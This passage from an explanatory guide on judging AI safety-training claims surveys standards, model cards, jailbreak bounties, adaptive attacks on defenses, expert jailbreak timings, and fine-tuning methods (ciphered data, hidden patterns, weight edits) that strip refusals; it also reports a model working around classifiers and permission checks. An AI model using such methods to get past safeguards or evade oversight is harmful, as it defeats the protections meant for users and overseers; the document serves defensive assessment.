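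A separate document, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025), covers misuse of that kind. NIST describes it as voluntary best practices for identifying, measuring and reducing risks to public safety and national security. The second public draft, from January 2025, drew on comments from more than 70 experts and added an appendix on evaluating models. In October 2026, NIST's page for the overlays still listed AI 800-1 as a draft. A developer can say that it follows the draft guidance, but saying that it "complies with NIST's misuse standard" would be an overstatement.

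NIST's completed taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), sets out common names for attacks on machine learning and defenses against them. These names help a developer state precisely which attack it tested. But a defense's inclusion in the taxonomy doesn't show that it worked on a particular model.

| Document | Version or date | How it treats safety training |
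|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Version 2026.07 | A mitigation, to use in combination with guardrails and guidelines |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Continually revised, with no version number | A control inside the model that needs external mechanisms for high-risk uses |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | August 3, 2026 | Ranks risks instead of controls; advises building systems that stay safe when the model is fooled |
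| NIST AI 100-2 | March 2025, final | Classifies attacks and mitigations without certifying any model |
| NIST AI 800-1 | January 2025, second public draft | Voluntary guidance on misuse, still a draft |
| NIST SP 800-53 overlays | Project page of October 20, 2026 | No language-model overlay yet |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | July 2025 | An example of a safety mitigation, which must be robust to attack |
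| ETSI baseline | April 2025 specification, later EN 304 223 | Not the subject of any of the 13 principles |

MITRE's entry on alignment has a modification date of July 31, 2025, but cites papers from May and June 2026, so an assessor should record the version of the whole catalog. OWASP can change the AI Exchange page at any time, so anyone who relies on its wording should save a dated copy.

A long list of frameworks can also look like more evidence than it is. MITRE cites OWASP's Top 10 as a source for its entry on guardrails. According to Invicti, OWASP's 2026 edition has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine outside frameworks, including MITRE's ATLAS. A developer could follow these links and list half a dozen frameworks beside a single safeguard without anyone having tested it further.

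### Reading a model card

A model card is better evidence than a citation, because someone has at least run the model and measured its responses. But the names of the tests can mislead. Spelda and Stritecky point out that "red teaming", the usual term for attacking a model to find its faults, isn't a well-defined practice. It can mean a specialist working for weeks or a program sending a list of prompts.

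They go further and argue that public claims about AI safety have become acceptable because developers perform the routines of alignment and red teaming, even though these tools can't make models as safe as claimed. In their view, the routines help companies manage unease about commercial AI. This is a fair criticism of a card that says a model "is safe" after extensive testing. It applies less to a card that reports a failure rate on a described test, since an outsider with enough access can repeat the test and may get a different result.

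Some model cards report unfavorable results. For example, Anthropic disclosed in its September 2026 system card that Mythos 5.1 did somewhat worse than its recent predecessors on single harmful requests, which is a reason to take the rest of the card more seriously.

A comparison with an earlier model is of little use unless the card also gives the underlying rates. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Flash described a 4.1% regression from Gemini 2.0 Flash in the safety of text replies, as scored by an automated test. A reader can't tell from the change alone whether Gemini 2.0 Flash broke Google's rules once in ten requests or once in ten thousand.

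A reader can next check whether the testers adapted their attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker studies how the safeguard responds and changes the attack accordingly, while a fixed test uses prompts chosen beforehand. xAI's August 2025 model card for Grok 4 gave the share of harmful requests that the model answered, both with and without jailbreak text added to the prompts. The test with jailbreak text is more demanding, but a developer can train a model to recognize jailbreak text the developer already has, and someone looking for dangerous help will keep changing the text.

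OWASP recommends continuous validation, which means regularly running a model on a test set, to detect sudden changes in the model, including some that result from tampering. But it says this "is not a strong countermeasure against evasion attacks", in which an attacker crafts an input to make the model fail. A steady refusal rate from one month to the next shows that the model hasn't changed much on the test prompts, but attackers may still be finding more effective ones.

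Many model cards describe a deployed product with both safety training and classifiers active. If the product blocks 99 of 100 dangerous requests, the model might have declined all 99, or it might have declined 40 while a classifier caught the other 59. The difference may not matter to a customer of the hosted service as long as the classifier stays on, but it matters a great deal if the developer offers some customers the same weights with fewer classifiers, or if the weights leak.

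DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the open-weight R1 model, tested R1 with and without an external risk-control system and published the results in *Nature* in September 2025. It judged the safety of the model alone to be moderate, and considerably better with the system in place. Somebody who downloads R1 gets only the model, so the result without the risk-control system applies to them.

Meta took a position close to OWASP's on its open-weight Llama models, even though it has an interest in making them look safe. Its model cards told developers that the models weren't meant to be deployed in isolation and should be part of a larger system with additional guardrails as required. This leaves part of the safety work to the people who download the models, and some of them won't do it.

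For hosted models, an assessor should ask which configuration produced each number. A label such as "no safeguards" isn't enough, since Anthropic used it for a version of Mythos 5.1 that still refused malicious requests. OpenAI treats flagged users more strictly, so Astra can have at least two refusal rates with the same weights. If OpenAI's testers used flagged accounts, the reported refusal rate would be higher than an ordinary account's, and an attacker who opens a new account would probably start as an ordinary user.

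In its account of agents, MITRE says that an agent's alignment depends on its purpose, its tools, its privileges and the risks of the actions it can take. A model that reliably declines bad requests in a chat window may behave differently when it can delete files. The assessor therefore needs results from a system with tools similar to those of the agent being assessed.

A refusal rate applies only to the weights the developer tested, not to a version that a customer later fine-tunes. An informative model card states whether the developer offers fine-tuning, whether it tests the altered models, and who is responsible if refusals disappear. Before releasing open weights, a developer can fine-tune the model as an attacker would, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models. An ordinary refusal test on the finished model can't replace this step.

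### Where developers send a reported jailbreak

A developer's rules for reporting vulnerabilities show how it treats refusals in practice. Many technology companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for privately reporting security flaws. If a company considered its model's refusals a security boundary, it would presumably accept a jailbreak as a flaw, rate its severity and commit to fixing it, as Microsoft does for serious breaches of the boundaries in Windows.

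OpenAI took the opposite approach when it opened its bug bounty in April 2023. It excluded jailbreaks and other problems with the content of a model's replies, though researchers could report them through a separate form. OpenAI explained that model safety issues aren't individual bugs that it can fix directly. This is reasonable, because a programmer can often correct a faulty permission check with a few lines of code, but retraining a model against one jailbreak may leave many similar ones working.

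By giving that reason, OpenAI also admitted a limit of the safeguard, since a security team can't promise to fix a vulnerability if it doesn't know how to fix vulnerabilities of that type. OpenAI's rule was therefore consistent with treating refusals as a useful layer of defense that attackers will sometimes get through.

In August 2024 Anthropic announced a separate bounty program for some of these failures. The program, run with HackerOne, offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as weapons and cybersecurity. In 2025 OpenAI ran a similar program for biological risks, offering $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of the company's test questions on biology and chemistry.

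These programs resemble Microsoft's payments for bypasses of some of its defense-in-depth features. Microsoft wants to know about a bypass and may work hard to make the next one more difficult, but it doesn't promise that the safeguard will hold. The programs' conditions also show which failures worry the developer most, since they pay thousands of dollars for a method that works across a whole set of weapons questions and nothing for a trick that produces one rude joke.

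Google distinguishes between the content a model produces and the actions a product takes. When it started a reward program for AI vulnerabilities in October 2025, it excluded jailbreaks and asked people to report harmful content through its products' feedback tools. But it offered rewards for attacks that make a product act against its user. For example, Google counts it as a security problem if planted text causes an assistant to unlock the user's front door.

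This distinction matches the difficulty of fitting refusal training under NIST's definition of a security control. The homeowner has lost control of their own property, and an engineer can fix the product by requiring confirmation before any door opens. Dangerous advice from a chatbot may do far more harm than the open door, though, so excluding it from a security program doesn't mean it is less serious.

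Companies change these rules, sometimes for a single model, so an assessor should read the version in force for the product under review. If the developer calls safety training a security control in its sales material but excludes every bypass from its security program, the assessor should give more weight to the exclusion, because it determines what happens after someone reports a bypass.

### Rewriting a claim so that someone can test it

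Anthropic's September system card makes the typical claim that Mythos 5.1 refuses malicious requests at rates comparable to those of other recent Claude models. The claim may well be true, but it is of limited use for judging a real system because it doesn't specify what the requests were about, how hard the sender tried to get the model to comply, or how much the rates can differ and still count as comparable.

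A testable version would look something like the following, in which the dates and all the numbers are invented:

> From August 3 to August 14, 2026, ten experienced testers tried to obtain working code for 20 specified cyberattacks from the released version of the model. They had ordinary accounts, could send only prompts, and could change their approach after every reply. Each had 40 hours. All classifiers were off. The testers obtained working code for 3 of the 20 attacks.

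The attacker is now a skilled person with an ordinary account and 40 hours. An attacker with the weights or a month to spend would require a different test. The outcome is working code, which another expert can run, so the result doesn't depend on whether a reply sounded harmful. With the classifiers off, any protection comes from the model itself. The developer should publish a second result with the classifiers on, since most attackers would face them.

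Three successes in 20 is a rate of 15%, but 20 is a small sample. If the 20 attacks are a random sample from a larger set, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. An assessor who needs to know whether the rate is below 5% should ask for a larger test.

A developer might hesitate to publish the rewritten claim partly because it is less flattering than the original. Readers who see "comparable to other recent models" may assume that the other models were good enough, while readers who see "three of 20" have to decide whether that is acceptable. Their answer depends on the harm, since a company might accept that result for code that defaces websites but not for code that shuts down hospitals.

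Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5.1 worked around classifiers and permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored staff completions is already closer to this form, since it specifies an outcome, a rate and a setting. It doesn't specify an attacker because the behavior arose during ordinary work.

How many events that rate represents depends on the number of completions. If a company's staff generated a million completions a day, a rate just under 0.01% would mean almost 100 such events daily. The figure also includes only events that the monitoring detected. An assessor would want to know the total number of events, how serious the worst one was, and how often the monitoring misses events that testers stage.

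A claim about planted text needs different details. The attacker might be able to send the user one email but not see how the assistant responds, and the outcome might be that the assistant sends private data to an outside address. The developer should state which tools the assistant had and whether anything outside the model could have blocked the outgoing message. Without that information, readers can't rule out that a low attack success rate is due entirely to a rule that prevents mail to unknown addresses.

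Every such claim needs a model version as well as a date. Anthropic released version 5.2 about ten weeks after the September card, and a result for 5.1 doesn't automatically apply to it. Spelda and Stritecky mention a proposal by other researchers for "reward reports", which a developer would keep updating with a system's training objectives, its implementation and the results of audits. Such a record would let an assessor see which claims the developer had retested after a change and which it had only copied from the previous card.

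## Testing safety training against someone who can only send prompts

Ideally, an assessor testing refusal training against an ordinary user would ask for a guarantee that no prompt will ever draw out a forbidden answer. Experiments give good reasons not to expect one, and some also measure how much work a jailbreak takes. In May 2026 a NIST scientist published what he presented as a proof that no AI system can offer such a guarantee, but his argument doesn't establish that.

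### Vassilev's proof

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) begins with a policy that divides all possible prompts into acceptable ones and unacceptable ones, which the system should block. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because an attacker can always make a longer one by putting a harmless sentence about the weather in front of an existing one.

The proof also needs a checker, which takes a statement and a proposed proof and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. Vassilev uses "checker" for all guardrails, including safety training, classifiers and approval steps.

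Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev relies on a later version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs. A short program can print a million zeros, but a program that prints a million random digits usually has to contain them, so it is about as long as its output. Vassilev's statement about a blocked prompt is that every program that outputs the prompt is longer than some number of bits, *n*.

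Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many blocked prompts, so the statement must be true of some of them. Suppose the checker could confirm it for at least one. A programmer could then write a program that searches through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs, from the shortest up, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.

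The search program consists of a fixed part plus the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to write down. If the fixed part took 50,000 bits and *n* were a million, its length would be:

50,000 + log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 50,020 bits

This program would have output a prompt that, according to a valid proof, no program of a million bits or fewer can output. This contradiction means the checker can't confirm the statement for any blocked prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many. Vassilev concludes that, whatever the policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it.

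Real models accept a limited amount of text, called the context window, so they can receive only finitely many blocked prompts. Vassilev considers two cases. In the first, short programs can output every blocked prompt, so the statement is false for all of those prompts and the checker has nothing to confirm. In the second, the statement is true of at least one blocked prompt, and the search program leads to the same contradiction as before.

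### Why the proof doesn't establish that a jailbreak exists

The statement that the checker can't confirm is about the length of a program, not about whether a prompt is harmful. Vassilev also takes every prompt in the argument from the set that the policy blocks. The proof therefore shows that some fact about a blocked prompt is unprovable, whereas a jailbreak is a prompt that gets through.

Suppose a policy forbids any prompt containing the word "bomb". A simple software filter can enforce this perfectly. Infinitely many prompts contain the word, so the theorem applies, and for some of them no checker can confirm the length of the shortest program that outputs the prompt. The filter still blocks them all, because it only has to look for the word. A filter that refuses every prompt also meets the theorem's conditions, and no forbidden prompt gets past it.

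The version for real models has a further problem, because the search program has to contain the checker. If the checker includes a neural network with a billion 16-bit weights, the search program will be about 16 billion bits long. A prompt that fills a million-token window has about 32 million bits, at four characters per token and eight bits per character, and a program can output it by storing it in full. So no prompt that fits in the window needs a program anywhere near 16 billion bits long, and the contradiction never arises.

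Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* gives the popular version of the result, that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt gets the AI to disregard them. This is false of a model that refuses every request, so any true limit has to concern models that also answer harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) accounts for this in its safety ranking of models, introduced on December 1. The ranking combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, because otherwise a model that refused everything would come first.

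Even if the proof worked, it would not be a reason to prefer classifiers to training, because Vassilev's definition of a guardrail covers both. Cohen and Fogel cited a proof of this kind when they argued that protection belongs outside the model, but such a proof would also count against many outside protections.

An assessor who knew that a jailbreak exists also wouldn't know how hard it is to find, and a password is useful even though someone could eventually guess it. Vassilev acknowledges that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find a jailbreak, and says this leaves defenders room to make attacks harder.

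When NIST announced the proof in June 2026, it passed on Vassilev's recommendations that organizations have red teams constantly search for new attacks, keep updating their guardrails against the attacks they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when one succeeds. The aim is to make a new attack take more resources than attackers have, which is close to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of work factor. This is good advice, but the case for it comes from experience with jailbreaks, and the theorem doesn't strengthen it.

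Ball, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models, no efficient filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones, and that an attacker can easily construct such harmful prompts. They assume, as cryptographers do, that certain problems are too hard for any efficient program to solve. A filter could stop the harmful prompts by refusing everything, but it would then block the harmless ones too.

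Ball and colleagues' theorem proves that such models exist, but not that Claude or ChatGPT is one of them. It is also more an argument for safety training than against it, because they conclude that a system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. That is a reason to want good judgment in the model itself as well as in a filter in front of it.

### Random tests and deliberate attacks

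Pérez-Acle's theorem on gatekeepers for AI-written programs also addresses the right question, whether a program will ever perform a forbidden action. Watching a program run can reveal a violation but never rule one out, because a program that has behaved well for 1,000 steps may still break the rule on the next one.

With a time limit, the gatekeeper can answer the question by running the program in isolation until the limit. Any faster method will be wrong about some programs. Pérez-Acle proves this by constructing a program that gets the gatekeeper's verdict on itself and then does the opposite. In a simulation with eight gatekeepers and eight time limits, only the gatekeeper that ran these hostile programs for the full time judged them correctly.

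Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. A gatekeeper that watched only the first eight steps wrongly approved up to 30% of the unsafe programs, depending on their length, while one that watched 128 steps caught every unsafe program whose status was known. That result doesn't show that the 128-step gatekeeper can resist an attacker, because anyone who knows how it works can defeat it every time by writing a program that waits until step 129 to do something unsafe.

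These results cover programs with an exactly defined forbidden action, and they don't transfer directly to prompts, where people may disagree about what counts as harmful. But testers of language models can make the same mistake if they draw their prompts from a fixed collection and treat the result as evidence about attackers who design prompts to defeat the model.

### Twelve defenses and attackers who adapt

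In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations published tests of twelve recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second*). The developers of most of these defenses had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. For each defense, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work and adapted it to that defense.

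Their automated attacks worked in rounds. A program proposed text, scored how close it came to the forbidden result, and used the score to choose what to try next. In some attacks another language model wrote the proposals, and in one version the researchers improved that model with reinforcement learning. Other attacks used the target's internal calculations. The researchers also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defenses by hand. The researchers manually checked the successful attacks to make sure none had merely fooled the scoring.

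| Kind of defense | Defense | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | 96% (2% on a fixed test) |
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% each (as low as 1% on a fixed test) |
| Added instructions | RPO | 98% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% each |
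| Filters | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| Hidden checks | MELON | 76% (95% if the attacker knew the method) |

The researchers tested each defense in isolation, so the first three rows are evidence about training alone. StruQ and Meta SecAlign train a model to resist prompt injection. Only Circuit Breakers mainly trains a model to resist users who want dangerous help, and it failed on every harmful request in the researchers' benchmark. Circuit Breakers is a research method, so this result doesn't show how often the same attack would succeed against a large commercial model's safety training.

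The success rates do not estimate what an ordinary user could achieve. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how much effort it took. Some of the automated attacks also received information that a chatbot's users never see, such as a filter's confidence score. The competition is better evidence about someone who can only send prompts. Its contestants had limited information and feedback, but they collectively succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

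Testing a defense against a fixed list of attacks makes it look better than it is, partly because the developer may have trained on the same attacks or very similar ones. Image recognition researchers learned years ago that training a model on attacks prepared in advance didn't protect it from new ones. Models gained meaningful protection only when researchers generated new attacks against them throughout training, and even then only against the types of attack used.

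Keeping the test secret solves part of this problem. The security company Gray Swan, which publishes safety tests of new models, keeps its prompts private so that they don't end up in training data. But even a secret list is fixed before the test begins, so it measures only how the model does on those prompts. An attacker reads the model's replies and adjusts the next prompt based on what seems to be working. Nasr and colleagues have found that a defense that stops almost every attack in a public benchmark often gives way quickly once someone designs a new attack for it.

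The safety ranking from Artificial Analysis has this weakness too. One of its five tests measures whether refusals survive common jailbreaking techniques, and the company plans to add more sophisticated techniques later. The ranking also doesn't compare safety training fairly. The company ran open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers, but reached proprietary models through their developers' services, where classifiers may have been active, so a proprietary model could rank higher thanks to a classifier. Each setup does fairly imitate what an attacker would face.

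### How long a jailbreak takes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for leading developers, records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. It counts an attack as successful if the model's answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. By December 2025 the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

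The time needed to break a system varied widely. The report compares two leading systems, released six months apart, that the institute tested on requests for help with biological weapons. The first took ten minutes to break, through a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and a new method, about 40 times as much expert effort. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

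Those seven hours measure the whole system, so an assessor can't attribute all of that time to safety training. The UK AI Security Institute credits the progress to several changes, including better training, additional real-time monitoring, and developers' efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly. It didn't publish a time for the second model with training alone.

The hours also vary by topic, which is more evidence that they depend on the whole system. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) gave figures of five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The institute explains that a developer may build a monitor for only one subject, and that topics with few innocent uses are easier to defend. An assessor worried about cyberattacks therefore shouldn't rely on a time measured on questions about biology.

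A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to jailbreak. When the institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The effort a developer put into defenses seemed to matter much more.

Experts were still finding universal jailbreaks in 2026, sometimes quickly. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI developed one for GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

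OpenAI put far more effort into looking for weaknesses in its next model. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single GPU. Yet AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's account of the same card. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, and AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

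*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, reports a July test of how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. An attacker could break the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test. FAR.AI was testing the developers' safeguards, so these results don't isolate the effect of training either.

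GPT-5.6 withstood FAR.AI's test after AISI had broken it repeatedly. OpenAI had fixed the reported attacks by then, and AISI's experts may have had more time, more skill or better access than FAR.AI's team. An assessor should look up what resources each team had before comparing the two results.

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's US counterpart within NIST, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most resistant model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The difference is large, but the technique was already known, and the American developers may have trained their models against it. CAISI and AISI also assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 together in 2026, but they measured its ability to carry out cyberattacks rather than its refusals.

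Hours of expert work are a better measure than a success rate on a fixed list, since an assessor can compare them with the effort a real attacker could put in. But the hours needed can fall suddenly if the search for jailbreaks is automated. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once such a program exists, a measurement of how long people need to find a jailbreak by hand may no longer be relevant.

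### Trying again

Many tests report the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If that chance is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the safety training, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99^100) and more than a 99% chance in 500. To keep the chance below 5% for someone who makes 1,000 attempts, a model would have to fail no more than about once in 20,000 attempts. A tester would need nearly 60,000 attempts in a row without a failure to show this at the usual 95% confidence level.

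Current models are not close to that. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of succeeding against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and more than a 99% chance against Neon. These tests measure how well safeguards hold, so safety training alone might do worse.

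But attempts often aren't independent. Suppose a model fails on 1% of attempts in a test. It might have a 1% chance of failing on each prompt, because of the randomness in how it picks tokens. Or it might always fail on one prompt in 100 and never on the others. Then sending the same prompt 100 times is no better than sending it once. But 100 randomly chosen prompts still have about a 63% chance of including one that works, and an attacker who finds it can reuse it successfully every time.

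The attacker's skill matters too. Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to break anonymous models, and it reports 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people, with a success rate of 2.8% per attempt. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Only 1,179 people, or 26%, ever succeeded. Some contestants probably gave up early, but those who succeeded did so 133 times each on average, which suggests that some had found methods they could reuse.

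The formula can therefore overestimate the danger from a casual user who keeps repeating a bad idea, and underestimate the danger from an expert who learns from each reply. If the developer closes an account after 20 suspicious attempts, an attacker with a 1% chance of success each time has only about an 18% chance of succeeding before losing the account. That protection comes from monitoring, not from the model's training, and it is weaker if the attacker can easily open new accounts.

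### What to require of a test

A useful test starts with testers who know how the model's defenses work and can change their methods as they go. Nasr and colleagues advise companies to give human testers details of every defense. Some attackers who start without this information will work it out, and a defense that works only while nobody understands it could fail as soon as someone publishes an explanation.

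The test should use both people and automated attacks, since each may find weaknesses the other misses. The assessor should set the budget based on who would want the forbidden answer and what they could spend. A week of work by one skilled person might be a reasonable budget for simulating someone planning a fraud, but not a government that wants a weapon. The developer should report the hours and money spent before the first success and before the first universal jailbreak, even if the testers later found faster methods.

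An ordinary customer usually can't turn off the classifiers and account bans to test the training alone, so the developer or an institute with special access has to run that test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* says its results come from offline evaluations unless otherwise noted, so an assessor should ask which of the live service's protections were active in them.

An expert in the subject should read at least a sample of the answers, because automated graders are also models that an attack can fool. Testers can ask a version without safeguards the same questions, as AISI does with a comparable model, to measure how much useful help the jailbreak recovers. They should also report how often the protected model refuses harmless requests on the same subjects.

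If the testers break the model and the developer fixes it, the same testers should get to attack the fixed version, with enough time to look for variations of their attack. Otherwise the assessor knows only that the old prompt no longer works. If nobody breaks the model, the developer should publish the effort spent and the methods tried instead of calling the model secure, because, as Nasr and colleagues write, an experiment can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

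## Testing safety training against someone who can retrain or edit the model

An attacker who can only send prompts has to get past a model's refusals with every request, but one who can change the weights can remove the refusals once and then ask for anything in plain language. Researchers have been removing refusals this way since 2023, at costs from under a dollar to about $1,200.

The danger depends on who runs the altered model. A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model doesn't have access to the weights, so the provider can inspect the training examples, test the result and refuse to run it. Someone who has the weights can alter and run the model without any of those checks.

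### Fine-tuning through a provider's service

Companies use fine-tuning services to teach a model a house style or a narrow task, such as sorting insurance claims. The customer uploads example conversations, the provider trains a private copy of the model on them, and the customer uses that copy through the provider's API.

In October 2023, Qi and colleagues used a fine-tuning service available to customers to train OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples. This cost less than a dollar, and the resulting model answered nearly any harmful request. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary datasets with nothing harmful in them weakened a model's refusals, though not as much.

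OpenAI has automatically screened customers' training data since it opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it later began testing the finished models for safety. Screening should catch an upload of ten bomb recipes. Researchers have since looked for harmful training data that doesn't look harmful.

In 2024 Halawi and colleagues taught GPT-4 a cipher and fine-tuned it on harmful examples written in that cipher, which hid them from OpenAI's checks. The resulting model complied with 99% of harmful requests written in the cipher but behaved normally in plain English, so an ordinary safety test would have found nothing wrong. In 2025 Murphy, Bowen and colleagues mixed a small share of harmful examples into harmless fine-tuning data. They reported that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained on this mix fully complied with requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks.

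Another 2025 paper, *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs*, by Xander Davies and colleagues, describes an attack in which each training example is harmless on its own, but a pattern of wording across the examples carries the forbidden information. The researchers used this attack on OpenAI's fine-tuning service to obtain answers to harmful multiple-choice questions. Picking the right option is much easier than writing working instructions, but the result is a serious problem for any filter that judges one example at a time.

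Harmless data can also weaken safety training even when it contains no hidden pattern. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) safety-trained a small Llama 2 model themselves so that they knew exactly what the training contained. They then fine-tuned one copy on 100 harmful examples and another on 100 harmless questions that asked for lists. The list questions weakened the safety training slightly more than the harmful examples did.

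Screening for harmful text would miss those lists, so Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, propose screening for the effect of each example instead. Their method looks at the first word of the model's reply to a dangerous request. Many refusals start with "I", as in "I can't help with that", and many compliant replies start with "Sure". Before choosing a token, a model gives each candidate a raw score, and the researchers use the gap between two of these scores as a quick measure of safety:

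*S* = score("I") − score("Sure")

The method estimates how much *S* would fall if the model trained on a given example. An example that would lower *S* a lot is suspicious, even if its text looks harmless. Scoring a whole dataset takes about as much compute as training on it once.

The provider fine-tunes on everything the customer uploaded and tests the result. If the model passes, the provider releases it. Otherwise, it removes the most suspicious examples, retrains from the original model and tests again. It rejects the job if it can't produce a model that is both safe and good at the customer's task. Hu and colleagues tried this on datasets that mixed useful and harmful examples, and attacks on the finished models succeeded less than 6% of the time.

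For that figure, Hu and colleagues assume that the provider's safety test is accurate, and they exclude ciphers and backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when it sees a secret trigger. GradShield may therefore stop a careless customer or an unsophisticated attacker, but the researchers don't claim it would stop Halawi's attack.

The fine-tuned model still runs on the provider's computers, so an assessor should check whether it runs behind the same classifiers as the standard model. If it does, the classifiers may deserve some credit as protection against a malicious customer. The model's refusals deserve very little, because that customer can pay to have them trained away.

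### Losing refusals by accident

Most customers of a fine-tuning service don't want to remove a model's safety training, but they can weaken it by accident. Suppose a furniture shop fine-tunes a model on 16,000 old customer conversations so that it can summarize them. The summaries are good, and the shop puts the model on its website without checking whether it still refuses to explain how to make a bomb. If it no longer does, any visitor can take advantage of that, even though no attacker has retrained or edited the model.

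Hsiung and colleagues measured this kind of loss. Their model had a harmfulness score of 63.33% before safety training and 3.33% after training on about 7,700 safety examples. They then fine-tuned it on four datasets, with and without extra examples of safe behavior mixed in as a simple precaution.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness score afterward | With safety examples mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| 52,000 ordinary instructions and answers | 32.33% | 21.67% |
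| 16,000 chat conversations with summaries | 29.67% | 2.67% |
| 100 harmless questions asking for lists | 69.67% | 60.67% |
| 100 harmful questions and answers | 64.00% | 44.33% |

Training the model to summarize chats made it about nine times as harmful by this measure. Adding safety examples almost completely repaired that damage, although they made up only 3% of the data. This helped less when the model was trained on the ordinary instructions. There, tying safe behavior to a secret phrase that the provider adds to each conversation worked much better, lowering the score to 3.67%. Neither method did much to reduce the harm from training on the 100 lists.

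Refusals were also more fragile when the original safety examples resembled the customer's data. In the most extreme comparison, choosing dissimilar safety examples lowered the harmfulness score by about ten percentage points. The researchers suggest that providers consider this similarity when choosing a model for a customer, and keep their safety data private so that attackers can't look for similar material. The main experiments used Llama 2 models from 2023, so the exact percentages may not apply to a current commercial model.

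Newer models have the same weakness, though. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for open-weight models, found that fine-tuning on harmless data made models more harmful with little loss of ability. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, an ordinary Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious attacks. These scores reflect the most harmful result from 40 training configurations for each kind of fine-tuning, so a typical customer would probably see less damage.

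Companies that discover a model has lost its refusals can train it to refuse again, but this may not fully work and can make the model worse. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the refusals from several models and then tested six ways of restoring them. The best method made the models much safer in most cases, but it also made Llama 3.1 noticeably worse at ordinary tasks. Some of the retraining made Gemma 2 less safe in cases where the original attack had failed to remove its refusals.

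An assessor can treat accidental loss of safety training as a quality control failure rather than an attack. Whoever customizes the model needs to measure its refusal rate again afterward. Repeating the test gives good evidence in this case because nobody designed the customer's data to defeat it.

### Holding the weights

In 2023 Lermen and colleagues removed the refusals from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model, which has 70 billion weights, for less than $200 on a single graphics processor. Afterward the model refused about 1% of harmful requests on two benchmarks.

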